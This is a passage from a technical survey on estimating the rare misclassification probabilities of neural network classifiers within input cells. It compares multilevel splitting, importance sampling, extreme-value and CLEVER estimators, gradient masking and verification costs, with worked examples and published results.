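A result of zero means only that the running product fell below P_min. Webb and colleagues return zero because the final estimate would also have been smaller than P_min, but λ_i itself may be larger than P_min. Even if every estimate were accurate, a cell with δ = 10^-7, and so λ_i = 10^-14, would get a result of zero when P_min is 10^-12. Such an error is negligible in ordinary use, but Webb and colleagues acknowledge that it matters if there is an attacker. A positive result, by contrast, comes with counterexamples, so it proves that the cell contains errors.

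#### Correlated points

The points at each level descend from a small group of survivors, and after a limited number of moves they may still resemble one another. This makes the recorded shares less accurate than the formula for independent points implies, and can bias them. Webb and colleagues saw such a bias when they kept half of the points at each level instead of a tenth, which in theory lowers the variance. The bias was larger for rarer violations, and the number of moves, which had made little difference when they kept a tenth, became important. They settled on a tenth as a compromise.

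The problem is worse in high-dimensional cells, because a random change to hundreds of inputs at once is likely to be rejected unless it is tiny, and tiny changes move a point slowly. *Subset sampling method*, in the documentation of the open-source uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, warns that the ordinary Metropolis–Hastings sampler becomes inefficient with many inputs and recommends a modified version.

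#### Isolated error regions

Splitting relies on being able to reach points with negative margins through points with small ones. The example cell has two error regions, at opposite corners. After the first level, the surviving points occupy two separate triangles, and short moves cannot carry a point from one to the other. This does little harm here because both triangles shrink at the same rate.

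The result is very different if the margin does not fall gradually around some of the errors. Suppose the cell also has a small square hole at its centre that takes up 0.00001 of the area. The margin is −1 inside the hole and close to 0.999 immediately outside it, and the true λ_i is now 0.000011. Suppose also that no move changes either input by more than 0.1. The points kept after the first level are near the corners and cannot reach the centre, so the algorithm finds the hole only if one of the 10,000 initial points falls in it. In about 90 per cent of runs none does, and the estimate is about 0.000001, eleven times too low. In most of the other runs a single point falls in the hole and its copies come to make up nearly all of the sample, which gives an estimate of about 0.0001, nine times too high. The estimates average to about the right value over many runs, although hardly any single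 estimate is close to it.

Repeating the run offers limited protection, because five runs have a 61 per cent chance of all missing the hole and giving the same wrong figure. A simple random sample of a million inputs would contain about 11 errors and need only a fiftieth of the forward passes of one splitting run. An assessor who uses splitting can therefore check the result with a modest simple random sample.

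Reliability engineers already know about this weakness. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) points out that subset simulation depends on easily overlooked assumptions about the shape of the failure region, and the 2019 journal version presents counterexamples. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes a branching version for cases in which the chains cannot reach every part of the region. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) still describe failure regions with several dominant parts as a prominent challenge. The tests by Webb and colleagues can show how often trained classifiers have steep, isolated errors inside a cell, but only for errors common enough to check by simple sampling.

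#### What the theory covers

*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is unbiased if every new point is an exact, independent draw from the region below the current level and the margin has a continuous distribution. Markov chains of finite length provide only approximate draws. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) assumes the same idealised setting, which rarely holds in real applications. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) proves laws of large numbers and central limit theorems for the estimate as the number of points grows without limit.

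None of these results gives an upper confidence bound on λ_i from a run with 10,000 points. Unbiasedness is not enough because an estimator can be right on average and still be far too low nine times out of ten, as the hole in the example cell illustrates.

The condition of a continuous distribution also matters in practice, because the worst 10 per cent are not well defined if many points have exactly the same margin. Ties can occur when a program computes margins from probabilities instead of raw scores, since 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1. If all the points are tied, the algorithm records a share of 1 and makes no progress.

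### A threshold test based on splitting

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned splitting into a test with a stated error probability. The test checks whether λ_i is below a threshold θ, without estimating λ_i itself. It keeps N points, often only two. At each step it removes the point with the highest margin and makes that margin the new level. It then copies one of the remaining points and moves the copy t times, keeping its margin below the level. If all the points are misclassified, the test stops without certifying the cell. If this hasn't happened after m steps, it certifies that λ_i is below θ.

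The value of m comes from an exact result by Guyader and colleagues. If every replacement is an independent draw from the region below the level, the number of steps before all points are misclassified follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/λ_i). For θ equal to one in a million and N = 2, the mean is 27.6 when λ_i = θ. A Poisson variable with this mean has a less than 1 per cent chance of reaching 42, so m = 42 keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a cell with λ_i ≥ θ below 1 per cent. With t = 40, the test takes about 1,700 forward passes. The exact rule for simple sampling needs 4.6 million correct inputs to support the same claim.

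This guarantee holds for a finite number of points, and Webb and colleagues' estimator has no equivalent. However, the guarantee still assumes perfect draws. For real chains, Tit and colleagues prove that the error probability converges to the stated one exponentially fast as t increases, if a single proposed move can reach every part of the space with at least some minimum density. The theorem does not specify how large t must be for a particular network.

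Two points also give a coarse answer. A cell with λ_i equal to one in a billion, a thousand times below the threshold, passes the test only about half the time. When the test stops early it returns an estimate, which for N = 2 is one half raised to the number of completed steps. At λ_i = 0.000001 a typical run completes 27 steps and gives an estimate of about 7 in a billion, more than a hundred times too low. The estimate is unbiased only because a few runs stop after far fewer steps and give values that are far too high. An assessor who needs a figure for the reliability model should use many more points. With N = 1,000 the typical error falls to about 12 per cent, and the run takes some 550,000 passes if 40 moves per step are enough.

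#### Certified cells with known errors

Tit and colleagues compared the test with a complete verifier on 225 ACAS Xu problems, using N = 2, t = 40 and a threshold of 10^-50. The test certified all 107 problems whose properties the verifier had proved, but also 9 whose properties it had disproved. They attribute the 9 wrong certificates to errors even rarer than the threshold, and report that ten repeated runs gave the same decisions.

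That explanation requires extremely small error regions. The networks have five inputs, so a roughly cube-shaped region with a probability of 10^-50 would span a ten-billionth of each input's range, which is finer than 32-bit numbers can normally resolve. Very thin regions, or properties violated only by a tie, could account for some of the cases. Two points with 40 moves each may also have missed larger regions, and agreement between ten runs does not rule this out.

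On MNIST, with a threshold of 10^-35, the test certified 99 per cent of images when each pixel could change by up to 0.015 and 85 per cent when the limit was 0.1. An incomplete verifier proved 82 and 22 per cent of images error-free at the same limits. Any error the test finds is real, so if the verifier is sound, the true share of error-free images at each limit should lie between the two methods' figures. The test took about a second per image, and the verifier took 6 to 9 seconds.

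Tit and colleagues also ran the test on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs. With a threshold of 10^-15 and only 20 moves per step, the test needed 1,000 to 1,550 forward passes per image on average, or 15 to 34 seconds. Simple random sampling could not check a probability that small, so the test's accuracy depends on whether 20 moves are enough in a space with more than 100,000 dimensions.

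### A bound in the other direction

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves a more recent guarantee, which protects only against overestimates. With 95 per cent confidence, the running product is never more than 20 times the true probability of reaching the current level, and for 99 per cent confidence the factor is 100. The bound holds at all levels at once, so the assessor may stop whenever the results seem sufficient. It assumes that each recorded share is, on average, no higher than the true conditional probability, which is the case if the chains have settled into the right distribution.

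This gives a lower limit on λ_i. For example, an estimate of 0.0001 supports λ_i ≥ 0.000005. The theorem does not provide the upper limit that a safety case needs, because an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy both its assumption and its conclusion.

SCARCE also replaces the margin with a learned score. A second network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close this list is to the lists for known failures. This is useful for systems without a natural margin, such as a language model that may produce unsafe text. A classifier already has a margin, and building the learned score requires labelled failures.

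On 100 MNIST images that had not been used to choose the scores, simple sampling gave an average error probability of 0.00403. The five best versions of SCARCE gave between 0.00402 and 0.00403, while ordinary subset simulation gave 0.0096, about 2.4 times too high. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the excess to a badly chosen failure threshold carried over from an earlier tool. The comparison is therefore evidence against that configuration, not against splitting on margins. An error probability of 0.004 is also high enough for simple sampling to work well.

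### Moves guided by gradients

The methods described so far use the network as a black box and propose changes in random directions. For most neural networks, a single backward pass computes the gradient of the margin. Webb and colleagues and Tit and colleagues both suggested using the gradient to shorten the chains.

The usual technique is a Langevin move, which combines a step along a gradient with random noise. An acceptance test then corrects for the preference for one direction, so the chain still converges to the intended distribution. If inputs are uniformly distributed in the cell, the target density is constant where the margin is below a given level and zero above it, so its gradient gives no direction. A gradient method can replace the sudden drop with a slope, for instance by making inputs gradually less likely as their margins rise above the level.

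*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) develops an estimator of this kind for neural networks and reports that it is highly efficient. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds Langevin moves to adaptive multilevel splitting and applies the resulting method to language models. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) uses gradients to move a set of points together.

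Gradients can reduce the number of moves needed, but the estimate is still unbiased only for perfect draws, and the assessor still has to judge whether the chains ran long enough. Gradients also don't help find the hole in the example cell, because at every point outside the hole's steep walls they lead towards one of the corners. Computing gradients also requires access to the network's weights.

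### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids Markov chains. The assessor draws independent inputs from a distribution that produces errors more often than the true one. To correct for the change, the assessor weights each input by its density under the true distribution divided by its density under the sampling distribution. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the misclassified inputs divided by the number of all inputs drawn.

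For the example cell with δ = 0.001, suppose the assessor samples uniformly from two squares with sides of 0.002, one at each error corner. Their total area is 0.000008, so every input has a weight of 0.000008. One input in eight is misclassified, which gives an estimate of 0.000008/8 = 0.000001. A thousand inputs give a standard deviation of about 8 per cent of λ_i, compared with 50 million forward passes for splitting.

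The saving depends on knowing where the errors are. An assessor who knew of only one corner would sample from that square alone and estimate 0.0000005, half the true value, with a similarly small standard deviation. Nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on autonomous vehicles, warns that rare failure rates in general can be underestimated this way, and that the underestimate is extremely hard to detect.

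Drawing a small share of the inputs from the whole cell makes the method unbiased again but does not solve the problem in practice. If one input in a thousand comes from the whole cell, an error in the missed corner appears about once in 2 billion draws, with a weight of 1,000. Almost every run gives half the true value, and a very rare run greatly overestimates it.

#### Finding every error region first

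*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) combines importance sampling with the kind of exact optimisation that verifiers use. The method assumes Gaussian inputs and a piecewise linear model, such as a ReLU network. It first finds the most likely input at which the failure occurs, called a dominating point. It then excludes the half-space beyond a plane through this point and repeats the search in the rest of the space until no failures are left. Finally, it samples from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one centred on each dominating point.

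The search keeps the sampler from missing a failure region. It also takes a lot of computation, because its last step has to prove that no failure exists outside the excluded regions, itself a verification problem. Bai and colleagues prove that the sampling is "asymptotically optimal". As the failure threshold rises, the probability of failure shrinks exponentially, while the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows only polynomially. In a test with two inputs and a random forest, the relative error of a single weighted draw rose from about 2.5 to 5 as failures became rarer, compared with a rise from 5 to 40 for a cruder importance sampler that drew uniformly from a box.

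The theorem describes how efficiency changes as failures become rarer, so it gives no confidence bound for a particular cell and sample. It also does not apply directly to the reliability model, which assumes uniformly distributed inputs. A change of variables can turn uniform inputs into Gaussian ones, and Tit and colleagues use one for their moves, but it is nonlinear, so the combined function is no longer piecewise linear.

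*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) replaces the exhaustive search with an adversarial attack, which is much faster. The paper reports accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledges that the result depends on how well the attack works and that the method cannot handle inputs as large as those of ImageNet. If the attack finds one error region and misses another, the method underestimates the misclassification probability without warning, as in the example.

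Importance sampling is generally difficult in high dimensions, which is partly why Webb and colleagues chose splitting. Weights multiply across independent inputs. If a slight mismatch between the two distributions raises the average squared weight by 1 per cent per pixel, the increase over 784 pixels is a factor of about 2,400, and the assessor may need thousands of times as many samples.

#### Work from 2026

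*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) tries to make the choice of sampling distribution more reliable. It first spreads the components of a mixture to cover the failure regions, then refines them under a constraint that limits the variance. It makes fewer assumptions about the problem than the method of Bai and colleagues but, unlike that method, does not prove that every failure region has been found.

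Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply importance sampling to language models by altering the model's weights to make a rare output more common. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, with probabilities down to one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The randomness comes from the text the model generates, not from an input's position in a cell, so their accuracy does not carry over to λ_i. Their evaluation is still stricter than those of the cell methods, because every event had an independently estimated reference probability. An assessor could do the same for a classifier by building test cells like the example, including some with holes, in which λ_i is known exactly at any level of rarity.

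## Extreme-value estimators

Extreme-value estimators draw ordinary random samples, fit a curve to the largest values and extrapolate it beyond them. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. Multilevel splitting instead samples the rare values.

The method rests on two theorems. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if the distribution of a sample's largest value, suitably rescaled, converges as the sample grows, the limit can take only three forms: the Fréchet, which has a heavy tail and no upper bound; the Gumbel, which has a light tail; and the reverse Weibull, which has a finite upper end point. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem states that, under similar conditions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Neither theorem specifies how large the sample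 or how high the threshold must be for these approximations to be accurate.

The best-known application of extreme-value estimation to neural networks is CLEVER, which estimates a distance. To get the probability that the reliability model requires, an assessor would have to fit a tail distribution directly to the margins.

### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced CLEVER to estimate how far an input can move before its label may change. Suppose the margin at the centre of a cell is g(x0), and each input may move by at most r. The gradient lists how fast the margin changes with each input. Let L be the largest sum of the absolute values of these rates anywhere in the region. The margin then falls by at most L × r, so it stays positive as long as

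r < g(x0)/L

In the example cell with δ = 0.1, the margin at the centre (0.5, 0.5) is 0.9. Its slope in each input is 1 or −1, so L = 2 and the bound is 0.9/2 = 0.45. This bound is exact because the largest error-free square around the centre has a side of 0.9, twice the bound. For straight-line distance, L is the Euclidean length of the gradient, √2, and the bound is 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.64, which is also exact before rounding.

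With more than two classes, CLEVER calculates a bound against each competing class and takes the smallest. The centre's margin requires only one forward pass, so L is the only unknown. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random inputs from the region, compute the gradient at each with a backward pass, and record the largest norm (the sum or length above).
2. Repeat this 500 times to obtain 500 maxima.
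3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood. Its formula is G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, where a is the end point, b the scale and c the shape.
4. Use a as the estimate of L and divide the centre's margin by it. If the result exceeds the radius R of the sampled region, return R.

Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull distribution because it has a finite upper end point, and a network's gradient norms have a finite maximum.

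Step 3 fails on the example cell because every gradient has a norm of 2, so the 500 maxima are identical and there is no curve to fit. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient norms of a ReLU network with one hidden layer take only finitely many values. The same is true of deeper ReLU networks, because they also consist of finitely many linear pieces. As the sample grows, its maximum therefore reaches the highest value exactly instead of approaching it gradually, and none of the three limiting forms applies. A large network has so many pieces that the sampled norms can look continuous. The reverse Weibull may then fit well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

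#### Comparing the score with the cell's radius

For a box-shaped cell with radius R, a score of R means that CLEVER estimates the cell to be free of errors. In the safe variant of the example cell, the centre's margin is 1.2 and the bound is 1.2/2 = 0.6. This exceeds the radius of 0.5, so the score is capped at 0.5. With δ = 0.1, the score is 0.45, which means the cell might contain errors, and it does.

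However, a score below the radius doesn't show that the cell contains an error. The bound assumes that the margin falls at its steepest rate everywhere from the centre outwards, but a real network may be steep only in a small part of the cell. The comparison therefore either estimates that there are no errors or gives no estimate of λ_i. A proven distance of 0.45 would give the weak limit λ_i ≤ 0.19 by the central-box argument, but an estimated distance doesn't support that limit.

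### How accurate the score is

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on 11 image classifiers, including three for the full-size photographs of ImageNet. They first checked the reverse Weibull fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. At the 5 per cent significance level, the fit passed for 93.3 to 100 per cent of images, depending on the network and target class, and in most cases for more than 99 per cent.

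These rates are suspiciously good, because a test at this level should reject even a correct distribution about 5 per cent of the time. The standard test was probably too lenient because it used the same 500 maxima as the curve fit. A good fit to the observed maxima is also weak evidence about the end point, which lies beyond all of them.

A stricter check compares the score with the distance to a known misclassified input. If an attack finds one closer than the score, the score is too high to be a lower bound. Among the three ImageNet networks, the score failed this check for 15 to 25 per cent of images on Inception-v3, depending on the target class, when measured by Euclidean distance. It failed for at most 4 per cent on MobileNet and ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was fairly small in the Inception-v3 cases.

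Their results for smaller networks include larger errors. For a simple CIFAR-10 network, with the most likely wrong class as the target, the average score was 0.599, but the attack found misclassified inputs at an average distance of 0.262. The average score was also too high for two MNIST networks, one with the same kind of target and the other with all three kinds.

On the ImageNet networks, no score exceeded the distance found by attacks when distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel, the measure that matches a box-shaped cell. But the scores were far below those distances. For Inception-v3 with a random target class, the average score was 0.002 and the average attack distance was 0.012. A score several times higher than the true bound might still have been below the attack's distance, so the test could have missed it.

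Each estimate takes a lot of computation. On a graphics card of the time, a batch of 1,024 gradients took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 for Inception-v3, so 500 batches for one image and one target class took about 24 and 74 minutes, respectively. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave much the same score. They suggest doubling the number of batches until the score stops changing, though a stable score can still be wrong.

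#### Comparison with exact values

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) made a direct check possible by introducing LipMIP, a program that computes the local Lipschitz constant L exactly for small networks. LipMIP encodes the forward and backward passes as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

They compared several methods on networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, for boxes in which each pixel could change by 0.1, and on networks with ten inputs trained on artificial data. A negative error in the table means the method's value for L was too low, which makes the distance too high.

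| Method | Kind of result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, artificial data | Time, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled norms | Lower limit | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipLP | Guaranteed upper limit | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| LipSDP | Guaranteed upper limit | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
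| LipMIP | Exact | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |

On the digits, CLEVER used 512,000 gradients and a fitted curve, but did only slightly better than taking the largest of 1,000 gradient norms. Underestimating L by 37 per cent makes the distance about 59 per cent too high. On the artificial data the error was in the opposite direction, so an assessor could not correct for it with a fixed factor. On both datasets, one of the guaranteed methods had an error of 39 per cent, always in the safe direction, and took either about as long as CLEVER or much less time.

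The comparison covers only tiny networks. The digit classifiers had 60 hidden neurons, and *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) describes the exact method as limited to a few tens of neurons. That paper extends linear bound propagation to gradients to compute guaranteed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of larger networks. *LipBaB* (2021) computes exact Lipschitz constants for more distance measures and classifies CLEVER as a heuristic.

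Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation of L within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. An estimator such as CLEVER may be accurate on many networks, but it can't have a useful guarantee of accuracy on all of them.

Researchers still use the approach. A review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, includes extreme-value theory among the main estimation methods. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) recommends Wood and Zhang's older version (1996), which uses slopes between pairs of points instead of gradients. Weng and colleagues had found that this version performed poorly on neural networks, with scores far above the known distances. *Planning with Learned Dynamics*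 (2020) uses the standard error of the fitted end point to overestimate L deliberately. This allows for random variation between samples, but not for steep regions the sample missed.

### Gradient masking

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected to CLEVER on principle because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also showed that CLEVER can fail under gradient masking, where a network still makes errors but its gradients become useless for finding them.

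His construction rounds each input up to the next of 255 evenly spaced levels before passing it to the network. Ordinary digital images have about this many brightness levels, so the rounding hardly affects the classifier, but it makes the gradient zero at almost every point. In the example cell with δ = 0.1, CLEVER would sample only zero gradients, treat the margin as constant, and return the full radius of 0.5, even though about 1 per cent of the cell would still be misclassified.

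CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, such as a staircase, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If a ramp takes up one hundred-millionth of a step, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of the 512,000 sampled points in the example cell falls on one. The function now meets the theory's conditions, but CLEVER almost always gives the same wrong answer. Even with the exact L, which is 200 million, the bound would be 0.0000000045, which is correct but too small to be useful.

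Goodfellow adds that rounding turns every non-constant function on a digital computer into a staircase function. A sigmoid unit, for instance, can become so flat at its extremes that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

#### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. If the network contains a staircase function, the designer can keep it in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function in the backward pass. They also pointed out that CLEVER uses raw scores, which avoids the flat ends of a final sigmoid or softmax layer, and that software computes gradients by the chain rule rather than from differences between rounded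 outputs.

They tested the remedy on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using two image transformations that mask gradients: reducing 8 bits per colour to 3, and JPEG compression. With the most likely wrong class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with compression. Masking therefore did not inflate the scores, which remained below the attack's average distance of 0.206 for the original network.

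This remedy works for the staircase example but does not resolve the objection of principle. In the example cell, it restores a gradient norm of 2 and a score of 0.45, but with the rounding, the nearest misclassified point is 0.449 from the centre. The difference is negligible here, but the score is still an approximation and can overestimate the safe distance.

The remedy also requires the designer to know which component masks the gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes networks that learn to mask their gradients during training, without any component designed to do so. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, classified 88.5 per cent of images correctly under that attack but none under a multi-step attack limited to half the pixel change. These results concern attacks rather than CLEVER, and this kind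 of masking may not inflate a CLEVER score. Gomes found that the training loss of such networks rises and falls sharply near the data, so random samples there would probably include large gradients. CLEVER is more at risk from a network that is flat almost everywhere and steep in places the sample misses.

The reply also introduces a second version of the score for networks with smooth components such as tanh. This version uses the gradient at the centre and the largest curvature nearby. It helped for some images but not others. The largest curvature again comes from a sample and a fitted end point, so the estimate still isn't a bound.

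### Extrapolating the margins

To estimate λ_i itself, an assessor can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the sampled inputs with the lowest margins. Let Y be a quantity that increases as the margin falls, and u a high threshold. The model is

P(Y > u + y | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail has no upper limit and is heavy. If it is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution. If it is negative, the tail stops at u + σ/|ξ|. The margin of a continuous network has a lowest value in the cell, so Y has an end point and the shape can't be positive.

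The example cell is an ideal test because its tail has exactly this form. Take Y = |x1 − x2| and δ = 0.001, so that an input is misclassified when Y exceeds 0.999. The probability that Y exceeds a value t is (1 − t)². With u = 0.9, one input in a hundred exceeds the threshold, and

P(Y > 0.9 + y | Y > 0.9) = (1 − 10y)²

This is a generalised Pareto distribution with shape −0.5, scale 0.05 and end point 1. Extrapolating to 0.999 means setting y to 0.099. The formula gives 0.0001, and multiplying by 0.01 gives the true value of one in a million.

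In practice the assessor has to estimate the shape and the scale, and the result depends heavily on both. The table shows the estimate of λ_i for three fitted shapes. The columns differ in what happens to the scale when the shape is wrong: it stays at 0.05, adjusts to keep the average excess over the threshold correct, or adjusts to keep the end point correct.

| Fitted shape | Scale stays at 0.05 | Average excess is right | End point is right |
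|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.000197 | 0.000089 | 0.0000001 |
| −0.50 (true) | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| −0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000023 |

With a fixed scale, a shape of −0.4 gives an estimate of about 2 in 10,000, nearly 200 times too high. A shape of −0.55 puts the end point at 0.991, below the 0.999 needed for an error, so the estimate is zero. If the end point is correct, the same errors in the shape change the estimate by at most a factor of ten.

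Errors of this size are realistic. With 10,000 random inputs, about 100 exceed the threshold, which gives the fitted shape a standard error of roughly 0.05. The largest value in such a sample is typically about 0.99, about 0.01 below the end point, which the fit has to locate to within 0.001. *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* (Drees, 2004) proved that maximum-likelihood estimates of the shape are approximately normal in large samples. However, the standard theory requires a shape above −0.5, and the example cell has a shape of exactly −0.5.

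An assessor can estimate the end point using a gradient search and guaranteed bounds as well as the random sample. The end point corresponds to the lowest margin in the cell, which the search may find and the bounds limit from below. In the example, a search that reaches the corner (1, 0) finds a margin of −0.001, which rules out any fit that gives a misclassification probability of zero.

#### More inputs, and errors outside the visible tail

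The shape depends on the number of inputs. In the example cell, inputs with margins within t of the minimum fill two triangles whose area is proportional to t², which gives a shape of −1/2. If the margin depends on all d inputs and falls linearly towards one corner of a d-dimensional box, the corresponding volume is proportional to t^d and the shape is −1/d. For a 784-pixel image this is about −0.0013. We could not distinguish that from zero with any realistic sample, so we would have almost no evidence that the tail has an end point, or of where it lies.

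Extrapolation also assumes that the rare errors continue the tail visible in the sample. The small hole at the centre of the cell, which also made multilevel splitting unreliable, breaks this assumption. Its margin is −1, but most samples of 10,000 inputs miss it. The fit then describes the corners and leaves out most of the errors. The theorem still holds, because it applies to thresholds close enough to the end point, and in this cell only points inside the hole are that extreme. But a sample that misses the hole contains no evidence that the threshold is too low.

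### Recent work on tail fitting

Junike and Oesting (2025) tested bounded-tail fitting on a five-input network that prices a financial option in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*. Their Y is the difference between the network's price and the correct one. Standard estimators often give a positive shape parameter, which is impossible for a bounded error, so Junike and Oesting estimate the end point first and then derive a shape parameter that is always negative.

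Junike and Oesting drew 100 test sets of 100,000 inputs each, fitted a tail to the 270 largest errors in each set, and compared the results with the frequencies across all 10 million inputs. The estimates were accurate for probabilities between 0.25 and 0.01 per cent. They became unreliable for rarer errors, which Junike and Oesting attribute to uncertainty about the end point. An error with a probability of 0.01 per cent occurs about ten times in 100,000 inputs, so the fit became unreliable roughly where simple counting also has too little data. The fit smoothed the results within that range but didn't extend the range by much.

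*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) uses a bounded tail to choose a classifier's decision threshold. In applications such as cancer screening, the aim is to miss fewer than one in N positive cases after seeing only N positive cases. The authors explain that methods without assumptions about the tail cannot give a useful guarantee at this level, much as n correct inputs cannot support a bound far below 3/n.

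Their guarantee assumes that the scores approach a generalised Pareto tail quickly. They call this assumption optimistic and note that log-normal scores violate it. They also warn that estimates of a negative shape parameter may be unstable in small samples. Their method compared favourably with existing ones on four real datasets, but it controls the error rate over a whole class of cases, not within a small cell.

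The strongest evidence for extrapolation comes from language models, using a method that assumes a tail without an end point. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, convert the probability to a score, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores on a logarithmic scale. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. Because the fit uses only ten points, the forecast is sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

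Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts because they had generated 100,000 queries for each substance they studied. An assessor extrapolating to one error in a billion usually cannot do this. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, says extrapolation is extremely difficult to evaluate in practice, and that this also makes it hard to compare methods or choose between them using data.

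*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) suggests using extreme-value theory to prove an upper bound on failure rates, with car crashes as an example. The crash probability is calculated from a distribution fitted to near misses. Without an allowance for errors in the fit and in the choice of distribution, the result is an estimate and not an upper bound. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) instead uses the theory to reject unusual or manipulated inputs.

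None of these studies tests a tail fit on the misclassification probability of an input cell.

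## The cost of assessing thousands of cells

The total time for an assessment is the average time per cell multiplied by the number of cells. The totals below use the averages that Zhao and colleagues published for five datasets.

| Dataset | Cells evaluated | Estimator | Time per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 62,500 | Simple sampling | 0.04 s | 42 minutes |
| Synthetic set 1 | 62,500 | Simple sampling | 0.03 s | 31 minutes |
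| Synthetic set 2 | 250,000 | Simple sampling | 0.04 s | 2.8 hours |
| MNIST | 170,000 | Multilevel splitting | 0.43 s | 20 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | Multilevel splitting | 6.74 s | 43 hours |

These figures date from 2021, and Zhao and colleagues do not name the hardware. Cells can be assessed independently, so 100 such machines would finish the CIFAR-10 assessment in about 26 minutes.

The image timings are surprisingly short for multilevel splitting. Webb and colleagues needed a few minutes for a single region around a CIFAR-10 image. Here, assessing a whole cell of the compressed space took 6.74 seconds, even though its λ_i is an average over small regions around many sampled images. One likely reason is that errors were common. The average λ_i was 0.107 on MNIST and 0.238 on CIFAR-10, and splitting needs only one or two levels to estimate probabilities this large. A more reliable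 classifier would need more levels and take longer to assess.

The totals also leave out most of the cells. The compressed spaces have 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, so even with ten cells along each dimension there are 10^8 and 10^16 cells. Assessing them all at the published speeds would take 16 months and 2 billion years, respectively. Zhao and colleagues evaluated only the cells with the largest operational mass. They suggest continuing until the evaluated cells hold, say, 99 per cent of the total mass, and setting λ_i for the rest to either 1 or an average. Setting it to 1 adds 0.01 to λ, which is twice the estimate for the running example. Using an average avoids this increase but assumes that the classifier does no worse on the unusual inputs in the remaining cells.

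### How long verification takes

With a limit of 100 seconds per cell, a verifier could take up to 17 million seconds, or 197 days, to assess the 170,000 MNIST cells on one machine. The real total is usually far lower because the verifier resolves most cells long before the limit.

Kaulen and colleagues list the time each tool took on each instance of the 2025 competition. On the last 151 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, the verifier nnenum took about 1.9 seconds on average, including 0.9 seconds to start. Two instances took 61.5 and 32.7 seconds, and no other took more than 6 seconds. Excluding start-up time, those two account for about 60 per cent of the total. Different tools are slow on different instances. α,β-CROWN settled both of nnenum's slow instances in under 9 seconds, while NeuralSAT took 94.6 seconds on the one that took nnenum 32.7. If one tool is slow to settle a cell, a short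 run of another may therefore be more effective than a longer run of the first.

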